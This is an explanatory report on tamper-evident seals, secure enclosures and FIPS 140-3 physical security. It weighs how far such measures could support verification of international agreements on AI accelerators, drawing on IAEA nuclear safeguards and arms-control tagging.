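# Tamper-Evident Seals, Enclosures and Mesh Sensors, from Arms Control to AI Data Centers

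## What seals, enclosures and tamper sensors are meant to do

Seals, protective enclosures and tamper sensors are physical devices that show when something meant to stay closed has been opened, or react when someone opens it. Customs officers put seals on cargo containers. Banks keep cryptographic keys in computers that erase the keys when someone drills into the case. The devices range from a strip of printed paper to a circuit board wrapped in fine wiring. They do different jobs, but everyday words like "secure" and "tamper-proof" don't distinguish between those jobs.

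### Four properties, four objects

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), a paper on using radio waves to sense intrusions into a server, distinguishes four properties. *Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves traces which an honest inspector can find later. *Tamper resistance* makes interference slow, costly or difficult. *Tamper detection* means sensing interference while it happens. *Tamper response* is an automatic action that follows detection, such as erasing keys, disabling hardware or sending a report. A draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2009) used similar wording and also defined *zeroization*, the erasure of stored secrets so that nobody can recover them.

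A paper seal across a cabinet door only provides evidence of entry, since anyone can tear it. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005), which draws on 13 years of work by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that a lock resists or delays entry, while a seal records that entry took place. A thief who cuts the seal and takes the contents therefore hasn't defeated it, because the next inspector will see the damage. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that inspection finds nothing. Johnston says a seal's effectiveness also depends critically on its use protocol, the whole set of procedures for buying, storing, applying, inspecting, recording and destroying seals.

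A safe is the standard example of resistance, because its thick steel delays a burglar. Drilling leaves a hole, so a safe also incidentally provides some evidence of a break-in, but a thief who has learned the combination may leave none.

A switch under the lid of a computer case can detect when someone opens it. If the switch also triggers a circuit that erases cryptographic keys, the case responds to tampering as well as detecting it. But the switch only senses the lid lifting, so it would miss someone cutting a hole through the side wall.

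A mesh-wrapped hardware security module (HSM) combines all four properties. An HSM is a protected computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys. The better-defended models sit inside a mesh, a dense pattern of conductors whose electrical properties change when someone pierces or cuts it. The mesh extends detection from the lid to the whole surface. When it detects tampering, the electronics inside respond by zeroizing the keys. Hard resin around the components adds resistance, and the damage to the module is evidence of the attack.

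*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) lists three goals that a sensor's designer has to balance: catching every intrusion, staying silent through legitimate events, and remaining feasible to manufacture. False alarms can be more disruptive with sensors than with paper seals, because a seal that tears by accident leads to an investigation, while a module that erases its keys by accident stops working.

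### Why no test can establish "tamper-proof"

None of these measures makes an object tamper-proof, although the term appears even in the standards literature. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) uses it as a heading. Johnston calls the claim that an object is tamper-proof "wholly unprovable". A test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, carried out with the tools and time they had. An adversary needs only one successful attack that the test left out, and can avoid the feature the designer considers strongest.

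Johnston's team had identified at least 105 distinct types of attack on seals alone, and every seal it had studied could be defeated. Johnston considers an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities worthless and thinks it should be redone. He also believes that all future seals will be defeatable, though defeating existing seals can't prove this. A successful attack proves that a particular seal, under a particular use protocol, is not tamper-proof, but no test can confirm that a seal is tamper-proof.

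Standards writers mostly aim to make detection of tampering highly likely rather than certain. ISO (2007), in a standard for cryptographic devices in banking, acknowledges that absolute security can't be achieved in practice and calls for management procedures that make unauthorized access highly likely to be detected if the device's own defenses fail. The previous US standard for cryptographic modules, whose text the storage vendor DataLocker reproduces, specified a "very high probability" of detecting penetration at its highest security level.

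### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

That standard's successor, FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) 140-3, is usually used to evaluate protected hardware in the United States and Canada. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out its scope and purpose and takes the detailed requirements from an international text, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012). A cryptographic module is the hardware, software and firmware that carries out security functions inside an explicitly defined boundary. FIPS 140-3 grades modules at four levels in eleven areas, including physical security, and each level builds on the one below. The testing firm atsec (2019) and a primer from the chipmaker AMD, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), summarize the physical requirements.

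| Level | Physical requirements | Properties required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective layer | None of the four |
| 2 | Tamper-evident materials; a covering that hides the internal workings | Evidence |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating; sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger zeroization; openings that resist probing; individually identifiable seals where the module uses seals; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Evidence and resistance, with detection and response at covers and doors |
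| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; defenses against deliberately induced faults | All four, with detection and response on every side |

The table includes temperature and voltage because circuits outside their normal operating range can misbehave in ways that expose secrets, and an attacker may push them there on purpose. At Level 3, a vendor can either build in sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys, or have a laboratory test the module at the extremes. Level 4 requires the built-in protection.

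Level 3 devices detect tampering with a lid switch, while Level 4 devices use a mesh. Staat and colleagues compared one product from each level. The module behind Amazon's key management service, which had Level 3 physical security, had a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that triggered erasure. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at Level 4, had an envelope with a mesh that monitored the whole module, along with voltage and temperature sensors.

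To get a certificate, a vendor has an accredited laboratory test its module. The laboratory submits the results to a validation program that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST explains that the program adds the module to a public database once reviewers are satisfied. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) describes the tests. For a hard enclosure, the tester reads the vendor's rationale for the material and checks the material's hardness at the coldest and hottest temperatures the module will face in storage, shipping and use. For zeroization, the tester gives the erase command, tries to perform operations with each unprotected key that the module held, and confirms that the erasure was too quick for an attacker to get the keys first. If the vendor's explanation is ambiguous, the burden of proof lies with the vendor.

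These checks are useful, but they test a module against a specification. They are not what Johnston means by a vulnerability assessment, which is an open-ended search for a new way in. NIST warns that conformance does not ensure that a particular module is secure. It describes the aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as example attackers, and limits the standard to sensitive but unclassified information. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that the required features exist and worked when a competent laboratory tested them, but weak evidence that they would hold up against a national intelligence service that can buy several specimens and practice on them for a year.

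Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, but thought it unclear how well they would hold up against state-backed attackers. Certificates also go out of date, and NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date when it would move remaining validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list.

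### Keys and attestations

A cryptographic key is a sequence of symbols that controls a cryptographic operation, such as scrambling or signing a message. Signing keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The scheme is secure only if it is computationally infeasible to work out the private key from the public one.

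An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. Typically, the manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it. Someone remote can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. Petrie and Aarne describe companies that apply this to AI training by having keys in the processors sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary key sign the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs then has evidence of how a developer trained a model.

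The remote party receives only numbers, and a valid signature shows only that someone used the key. It shows that a particular chip signed in its original condition only if the key cannot leave the chip and nobody has altered the hardware around it. Someone who extracts the key can sign any statement on any computer, and the signature will pass every check. Someone who changes the hardware that measures the software can get a valid signature on a false measurement without extracting the key. Stronger cryptography prevents neither attack, so the attestation is only as reliable as the physical protection of the key and its surroundings. Nvidia's confidential computing feature runs a workload in hardware-isolated, encrypted memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, but in April 2025, as Petrie and Aarne pointed out, Nvidia did not claim that the feature was secure against sophisticated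 physical tampering.

### AI accelerators, and who might tamper with them

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as a data-center GPU, built to train or run AI models. The silicon chip shares a *package* with stacks of fast memory, which hold the model's numerical weights while the chip works on them. The package sits on a *board* with its power circuitry. A *server* holds one or more boards, along with ordinary processors, network controllers that connect it to other machines, and a small management computer. In dense systems, the server is a flat tray. Servers fill a *rack*; Nvidia's NVL72, for example, links 72 GPUs in one rack. Racks stand in rows in a *hall* and share power and cooling.

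The tamper boundary is the closed surface inside which hardware counts as protected. A designer could make it small or large. Petrie and Aarne consider everything from a single chip to configurations larger than a rack, and IBM's security module is one plug-in card.

Petrie and Aarne assume that the most advanced AI models could pose serious risks to public safety and international security, which would give people other than the owner a reason to care what happens inside the hardware. Developing such models takes large numbers of accelerators from a highly concentrated supply chain, so the hardware is a natural place to apply rules. Outsiders might want to verify a developer's account of a past training run, or to limit what the accelerators can do in future. A cloud provider could serve as a trusted go-between within one country, but rival states may not find anyone they would all allow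 to look so closely. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose hardware that checks compliance locally and reveals only the result.

A *governed accelerator* is an accelerator subject to a rule that someone other than its owner must be able to check or enforce. Secure hardware usually protects its owner against outsiders. A bank, for example, buys a security module to keep thieves away from its keys, and its guards and locked doors help protect the module. With a governed accelerator, the potential attacker is the owner, who controls the building and can take as long as it likes.

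How much protection the accelerator needs depends on whether its owner minds being caught tampering. A *covert adversary* tampers only if it can expect to go unnoticed, while an *overt adversary* does not mind being noticed. A company that would lose its license if an inspector found an opened case is probably covert, and tamper evidence can deter it. A government that has decided to quit an agreement and keep the chips is overt, so tamper evidence will not deter it, and only tamper resistance and tamper response are useful.

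Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying how accelerators have been used, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For a guarantee about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around a rule on its use or extract the keys. An owner may also leave its seals intact for years and then tamper openly once it stops caring about inspections, because it still has the accelerators.

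## Why verification often relies on evidence instead of prevention

Tamper evidence can't stop an owner who has decided to tamper openly, but proposals for verifying that rival states follow rules on AI chips often make it the minimum requirement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would sign records of their own work. The proposal requires *secure boot*, a feature that restricts a chip to approved system software, to be at least tamper-evident, with tamper-proofing as a further benefit.

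Verification often relies on evidence partly because prevention is very hard when the attacker is a state. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call a measure tamper-proof only if tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. A state that owns the hardware has an enormous budget. A tamper-evident measure only has to ensure that tampering leaves a trace an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne also expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

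The other reason is political. Whoever can disable a chip remotely has power over its owner, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to find that unacceptable. A seal leaves the owner in control of the hardware.

### Verifying past use and controlling future use

To verify an AI developer's declaration of what it trained over the past year, an inspector could compare it with records kept by sealed devices attached to the developer's chips. Enforcement would instead require the chips themselves to block training runs that an agreement forbids. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that hardware set up only for verification lets its owner do anything, including stop verifying.

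This distinction underlies Petrie and Aarne's claim that evidence is enough for verification but not for guarantees about future use. They argue that a promise about future use isn't credible if the owner can later break it by physically disabling the mechanism. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes tamper-proof chips as "tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in".

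The argument for relying on evidence has five premises:

1. An inspector returns.
2. The evidence survives until then.
3. A violation matters only if it involves many devices.
4. Discovery brings a cost that the violator fears.
5. The harm is not complete before discovery.

### The inspector returns and the evidence survives

Inspectors need to know where the devices are, so Aarne and Petrie want a registry showing who owns each chip and ideally where it is, along with random on-site checks for tampering. They think a system could do without a registry only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody could break the rules with unprotected chips. They consider this very unlikely when states first come to rely on such hardware.

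The host state also has to let inspectors in. As Ansari points out, even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, operates with the consent of the states it inspects. But Baker and colleagues note that other parties could presume that a state refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

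An owner can destroy evidence by getting rid of the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company might tamper with a few devices and report them as lost. They propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, having devices log when they are switched off, and filming installed clusters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a tamper-evident log of chip activity as an example of a useful mechanism. A log is good evidence only if someone who breaks into the device can't rewrite it.

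Even when both premises hold, tamper evidence may not help much with enforcement. The chips are supposed to obey the rule between inspections, and a broken seal only proves that someone may already have removed the restriction.

### The violation involves many devices

The number of chips a violator must compromise depends on the rule. Aarne and Petrie think a violator would have to compromise many chips to get around rules on AI development, but only a few to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a small scale. Stealing a powerful model might take just one compromised chip.

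When a violation needs many devices, inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose the owner has tampered with a share *f* of its devices and an inspector examines *n* of them. Each inspection of a tampered device misses the tampering with probability *b*. A single inspection then finds tampering with probability *f*(1 − *b*). If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one inspection finds it is about

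1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *b*))ⁿ

If 5% of devices have been tampered with and inspections miss tampering half the time, each inspection has a 2.5% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of 100 inspections finds tampering is then 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, so an inspection method that misses half of all tampering can still be useful. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about Cold War seals, which people can apparently break but would probably struggle to break undetected on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators.

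The 92% depends on the misses being independent. If the owner instead has a single tampering method that is equally likely to fool every inspection or none, the average miss rate is still 50%, but the chance of detection falls to about 50%.

| Share of devices tampered with | Devices inspected | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if the method fools every inspection or none |
|---|---|---|---|
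| 5% | 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39% | 32% |

If misses are independent, every tampered device in the sample gives the inspector another chance to detect tampering. But when misses are perfectly correlated, all tampered devices give the same result, so inspecting more of them can't raise the chance of detection above 50%. Adding a second kind of inspection could, provided it fails for different reasons. If each kind independently had a 50% chance of being useless against the owner's method, the limit would rise to 75%.

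Correlated misses are likely in practice. A state that has practiced on specimens of a seal can use the same technique on every device. Aarne and Petrie expect participating states to know how the oversight system works, so a state could also test its technique against a copy of the inspection. A covert adversary would go ahead only if the technique worked. The 50% is a measure of the inspector's uncertainty beforehand. The chance of catching an adversary that has tested its technique this way could be close to zero.

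Sampling is also weak against small violations. If an owner has tampered with one device out of 100,000, then 100 inspections that each miss tampering half the time have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. This is a serious limitation if the device holds a model worth stealing.

Aarne and Petrie apply similar arithmetic to factory testing. If 1,000 devices are compromised and overseers sample one in every 1,000 devices produced, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device. (The footnote giving the formula mistakenly describes it as the chance of picking none.) They would still have to recognize that the device was compromised when they tested it.

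### Discovery costs the violator more than it hoped to gain

Suppose a violator gains *G* if its tampering goes unnoticed and loses *L* if it is detected. If *p* is the probability of detection, a violator that weighs the odds has no reason to tamper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. At 92% detection, a loss of about 9% of the gain is enough to deter it. At 50%, the loss has to exceed the gain, and at 5% it has to be more than 19 times the gain.

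The seal doesn't impose this loss, so other parties have to. Baker and colleagues list options including sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees, cyber or physical attacks, and abandoning the agreement in return. These also hurt whoever imposes them, so ideally the threat is enough. But threats don't always deter violations, even by companies with a lot to lose. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

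Deterrence can also depend on routes to a violation that have nothing to do with seals because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. If a state could build a hidden data center with, say, a 20% chance of discovery, raising the detection rate for tampering from 50% to 92% would do little to deter it.

A seal may also break by accident. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors facing ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or request a temporary pause of the cluster. These steps take time, which a violator may be able to use.

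### The harm is not complete before discovery

Some violations are quick. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. An inspector who visited once a year could find evidence of a run like that ten months after it ended.

Whether detecting a violation afterward is too late depends on the rule's purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it widely. If an inspector discovers an undeclared training run before deployment, other parties can still demand the tests. But if the rule is meant to stop anyone from creating a particular model, the harm is done once training ends. The same is true if thieves copy a model's weights, because finding a broken seal doesn't recover the copies.

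Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-evident enclosures where inspectors can examine the accelerators and there is no need to prevent misuse immediately. This is true of many verification cases, but usually not of enforcement, which aims to prevent the prohibited use.

### An IAEA-like standard of assurance

In April 2026, Ansari argued that hardware for governing AI should aim for tamper-evident assurance like the IAEA's rather than absolute tamper-proofing. He distinguishes three groups of attackers. Commercial actors would mostly exploit weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-resourced non-state actors could also carry out selective physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's voltage to corrupt a license check. For both groups, circumvention should cost more than compliance. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, so their attacks should leave evidence for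 inspectors to find later.

Ansari's main argument is that physical attacks don't scale. Editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a very capable state, and smaller violations would often matter less. This argument is convincing for attacks on the silicon, but less so for attacks on an enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could find a hardware flaw once and then exploit it systematically across many accelerators.

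Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacturing could affect an entire production run. Tamper evidence doesn't help much here, because a seal can show that nobody has opened a device since it was sealed, but not whether the device was already compromised.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits too, some of which Ansari acknowledges. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border detectors can pick it up, while a diverted chip gives off no such signal. The nuclear regime also took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

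The three groups differ in capability, but whether evidence is enough also depends on how much an attacker minds being discovered. O'Gara and colleagues account for this by classifying adversaries as covert or overt. Ansari's standard for states works only against covert adversaries.

### When the owner stops hiding

The strongest objection to relying on evidence is that it does not stop an overt adversary, a state that breaks out of an agreement, expels the inspectors, opens every enclosure and starts removing the restrictions on its chips. The other parties would know about the violation immediately, but the violator would still have the chips. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to look for flaws it could exploit.

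Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation launches. If growth in computing power slowed, they would stay useful longer. A state that could buy no more chips might therefore still have time for many training runs as long as DeepSeek's.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. If every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all of a facility's chips from a single point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to power off chips whose use nobody can adequately verify, with continual checks that they stay off. But both measures need the host state's cooperation. A state that is breaking out controls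 the building and its electricity supply, so it can switch the chips back on. This is a large sovereignty problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such problems outside their analysis.

Evidence can still provide warning. If the other parties can impose severe enough consequences before the breakout brings any benefit, even an overt adversary may decide against it. If they can't, the hardware needs a tamper response. That is much harder to build than a good seal, because an owner with 100,000 accelerators can sacrifice hundreds of them while learning how to defeat the response.

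## Seals and sealed containers in nuclear safeguards and arms control

The IAEA has used seals since the 1960s to check that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, seal its container, and return months or years later to see whether anyone has opened it. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to a video shown at its safeguards symposium (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). The IAEA reported 26,000 for 2023 and 27,900 for 2021. These are counts of seals checked during the year, so the number in place at any one time may be different.

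If every AI accelerator had its own seal, an owner with 100,000 accelerators would need about four times as many seals as the IAEA checks worldwide in a year.

### How a loop seal works

The usual design is a loop seal, a wire with a small body that holds both its ends. The inspector threads the wire through a container's lid and side, or around a valve or hatch, and then closes the body. After that, nobody can open the container normally without cutting the wire or forcing the body apart. The body has to be impossible to reopen without damage, or an intruder could undo it and close it again.

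An intruder could also replace the seal with a new one. A serial number offers little protection because a forger can copy it, so each seal also carries a mark with random details that even its manufacturer would struggle to reproduce, such as scratches in a blob of solder. The agency photographs the mark before or during installation and compares the photograph with the mark it finds later. The inspector also has to check the wire and the container, since a genuine, unopened seal doesn't show that the container stayed closed if the wire no longer holds the lid shut.

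Two photographs of the same mark are never identical, because the lighting, camera angle and dirt vary, so the inspector needs a rule for how much difference to accept. One approach is to convert each image into a string of ones and zeros and count the share of positions where the strings differ. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) used this measure for patterns of laser light. Unrelated strings differ in about half their positions, while two readings of the same object should differ in far fewer, so the threshold is set between the two. A threshold that is too lenient could let a good forgery pass, while one that is too strict rejects genuine seals. At 24,000 checks a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 24 unnecessary investigations.

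### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how inspectors thread a multistranded wire through the metal base and snap a double copper cap onto it. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces, which are hidden while the seal is closed.

Heidi Smartt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told Nuclear Engineering International that staff at the agency's headquarters in Vienna mark the inside of each seal with solder and scratches and photograph it before the seal goes out. At the end of the seal's use, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the inside with the photograph.

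The materials cost about a dollar, but Smartt estimated that examining the returned seals takes the work of about two staff members. The examination is partly subjective, because staff handle the seal and look for anything that worries them. This is a weakness, since Johnston's team at Los Alamos found a way to defeat every seal it studied. The delay is also a problem, because by the time staff in Vienna identify a forged seal, the inspector has left the site and the host has had time to deal with whatever the inspector would have wanted to look at next.

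### The field-verifiable passive seal

The replacement is the field-verifiable passive seal, made of aluminum and polycarbonate. Like the metal cap, it is *passive*, meaning it has no battery or electronics. Its parts have unique patterns etched into them, and inspectors can attach it without tools.

The main change is that inspectors can check the seal on site, using a reader with a special lens and light. When they attach a seal, they enter its location and take three reference photographs, which the system sends to Vienna along with a record of who attached the seal and when. On a later visit, they photograph the seal again with the reader and compare the images, so they can respond to the result immediately.

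Checking on site also makes the seal reader a more attractive target. Someone who altered its software could make it report a forged seal as genuine, so the agency has to protect its readers as carefully as its seals. The agency compared metal cap seals in a building that the inspected state didn't control.

Replacing the metal cap has been slow. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and usability, and make the seal acceptable for joint use (the IAEA shares some of its equipment with national and regional inspectorates). The agency produced seals for pilot use and planned to expand from 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (August 2025) still described the replacement as gradual.

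### Fiber-optic and electronic seals

The random mark can't protect against the risk that someone might cut the metal wire and repair it convincingly. Fiber-optic seals replace the wire with a cable that carries light. The Cobra seal's cable contains many thin plastic strands. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside the body cuts some of the strands at random. Light shone into the cable then comes out through the remaining strands in a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs. An intruder who cut the cable would have to rejoin the strands to reproduce the pattern. A Cobra seal costs about $100, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

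Electronic seals monitor the loop continuously. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends pulses of light around a fiber-optic loop and records when the loop opens or closes. A passive seal shows only that someone has opened the container since the last visit, while an electronic log can show that it was open from 10:05 to 10:45 on a Tuesday. The inspector can compare those times with camera footage and the operator's maintenance records, so the operator can do legitimate work without an inspector present.

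That feature would be useful in a data center, where technicians regularly have to open equipment. But electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each, need power, and are only as trustworthy as the electronics that keep the log.

The IAEA has started replacing this system with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025, it had deployed the new seal at eight facilities in four states. It finalized the design of a wireless version in 2024. Reliability doesn't seem to be a major obstacle, since the IAEA reported that its electronic seals, digital cameras and unattended monitoring systems achieved more than 99.9% availability, which it defines as fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses.

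### Continuity of knowledge

Measuring nuclear material takes time and can expose inspectors to radiation, and some spent fuel is very hard to reach once it is in storage. Seals let inspectors avoid repeating the measurement by providing evidence that the material they measured earlier is still there and unchanged. The IAEA calls an unbroken chain of this evidence *continuity of knowledge*, and it is only as reliable as the first measurement.

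Cameras can preserve continuity while a container is open or a crane is moving fuel between a pool and a cask, when seals can't. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025. A camera may miss something behind an obstruction, though, and someone has to review the footage. The agency has authorized image-recognition software for this review at seven facilities in Canada and says it substantially reduces inspectors' review time. Inspectors also put seals on the cameras to show whether anyone has opened them.

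Cameras and seals are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. At some sites, the agency covers every plausible way of removing material with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. It calls this *dual containment and surveillance*. In the year to June 2025, it approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

The agency is also relying less on individual seals. One system uses lasers to detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. Another maps a container with a laser to verify that it is intact, and inspectors used it on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

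### When a seal is broken or missing

A broken seal interrupts inspectors' continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material, but it doesn't prove that anyone took any, since a forklift or a careless worker can break a seal. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state to report without delay if a change in containment has made unauthorized removal possible. Inspectors can ask the operator what happened and check the explanation against camera footage and other records. To restore confidence in the inventory, they generally have to measure the material again. If the result matches the records, they attach new seals, and continuity of knowledge starts again from that measurement.

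Seals only work if inspectors can reach the material. Iran is a recent example of what happens when they can't. Shafaq News reported in 2026 that the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge over previously declared material at Iranian facilities hit by military strikes. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium survived or where it was. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

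Some of those seals may have survived and could save inspectors a lot of work, but they provide no assurance while nobody can inspect them. The IAEA (2026) said it had warned Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations, reports and access. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Former officials interviewed for RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) expected restoring continuity of knowledge to be one of the agency's toughest tasks.

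Inspectors can still weigh and analyze uranium after the seal on its container breaks. When a seal on an AI server breaks, they can count the accelerators and check them for alterations, but no examination of the chips will reveal everything they computed while the seal was broken. That gap is permanent unless a separate record survives, such as a log of network traffic kept elsewhere. Losing continuity would therefore be a more serious problem for verifying past computation than it usually is for verifying a stock of uranium.

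### Enclosures, and materials that bruise

Inspection equipment also needs protection, because it sits for months in a building that the inspected party controls. At nuclear facilities, unattended systems record data from radiation, temperature and pressure detectors. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), the computer collecting these data sits in a tamper-indicating cabinet. A *tamper-indicating enclosure* shows evidence of tampering anywhere on the container, including a cut through the back that a seal on the lid would miss.

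Cables have to leave the cabinet to reach the detectors, so someone could interfere with the signal on the way. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists faster detection of breaches in unattended systems as a capability the agency wants to develop, and gives checking the integrity of cable conduits as an example. This problem would be larger in a data center, because a server has far more connections than a radiation detector.

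Sandia has worked on seals and enclosures whose damage is visible without close examination. Its engineers soak small water-absorbing beads in L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to form melanin, the brown pigment in human skin and hair. They seal the beads inside a 3D-printed puck or between acrylic tubes of different diameters. If someone pierces the outer layer or pulls out the seal's wire loop, air gets in and the beads turn dark brown. The change can start to appear within an hour and is very easy to see within a day. It can't be reversed, even by putting the device back in an oxygen-free environment.

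The engineers mix beads of several colors, and the random swirl is the identifying mark. Cody Corbin, a member of the team, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors would ideally compare photographs, but that some facilities don't allow cameras. In those places a visible stain would still reveal damage, although a replacement would be harder to spot. On an enclosure, the stain may also show where the attack happened, and a surveillance camera might pick it up long before the next visit.

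This is a promising way to reduce subjective judgment, but the device was still a prototype when the engineers described it, and the IAEA was not a customer. It has to be assembled without oxygen, which could raise its cost. It also has to keep oxygen out between inspections, possibly for years, because a slow leak would look like tampering. The color change reveals only damage that lets in oxygen, so testing would have to include attacks designed to keep oxygen out.

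### Tags and seals under missile treaties

Arms control agreements often limit the number of weapons a state may have. An inspector who sees ten missiles at one base in May and ten at another in June needs to know whether there are twenty missiles or the same ten have moved. A *tag* solves this problem by identifying a particular object. If every permitted missile has a tag, an inspector who finds one without a tag has found a violation without counting the whole arsenal.

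Around the end of the Cold War, Sandia developed a tag for this purpose made of tiny reflective crystals in a clear coating on the missile's surface. The crystals produced different patterns of bright spots when lit from different angles, and these patterns would have been very hard to reproduce. But the START treaty of 1991 and the New START treaty of 2010 used simpler *unique identifiers*, serial numbers that the owner applied with its own technology. These are easier to forge than a pattern of crystals, but the owner doesn't have to let a rival attach anything to its nuclear missiles.

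The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 addressed a similar concern about the equipment inspectors brought. The host could examine it on arrival to make sure it had no functions unrelated to the inspection. Equipment stored at the point of entry stayed in "tamper-proof" containers, the treaty's term, inside a secure room that could be opened only with both sides present.

### The joint custody problem

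These rules reflect what is often the hardest problem in designing arms control equipment. The device has to work in the host's building, close to the host's secrets, and produce results that the inspector believes. According to Philippe and d'Errico, the inspector must show the host that the device has no hidden functions that could endanger the weapons or staff or take secret measurements, and the host must be unable to replace or alter the device in a way that changes the results. Specialists often call the host's check *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*.

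A tamper-indicating enclosure helps with authentication but makes certification harder, because the walls that keep the host from altering the device also keep the host from seeing what it does. One compromise is for the inspector to bring several identical devices and let the host choose some at random to take apart. If the inspector has rigged one device out of ten and the host dismantles five, the host has a 50% chance of picking the rigged one. The host then has to recognize the modification, and Philippe and d'Errico warn that even with complete access to the electronics, it can't rule out a malicious circuit.

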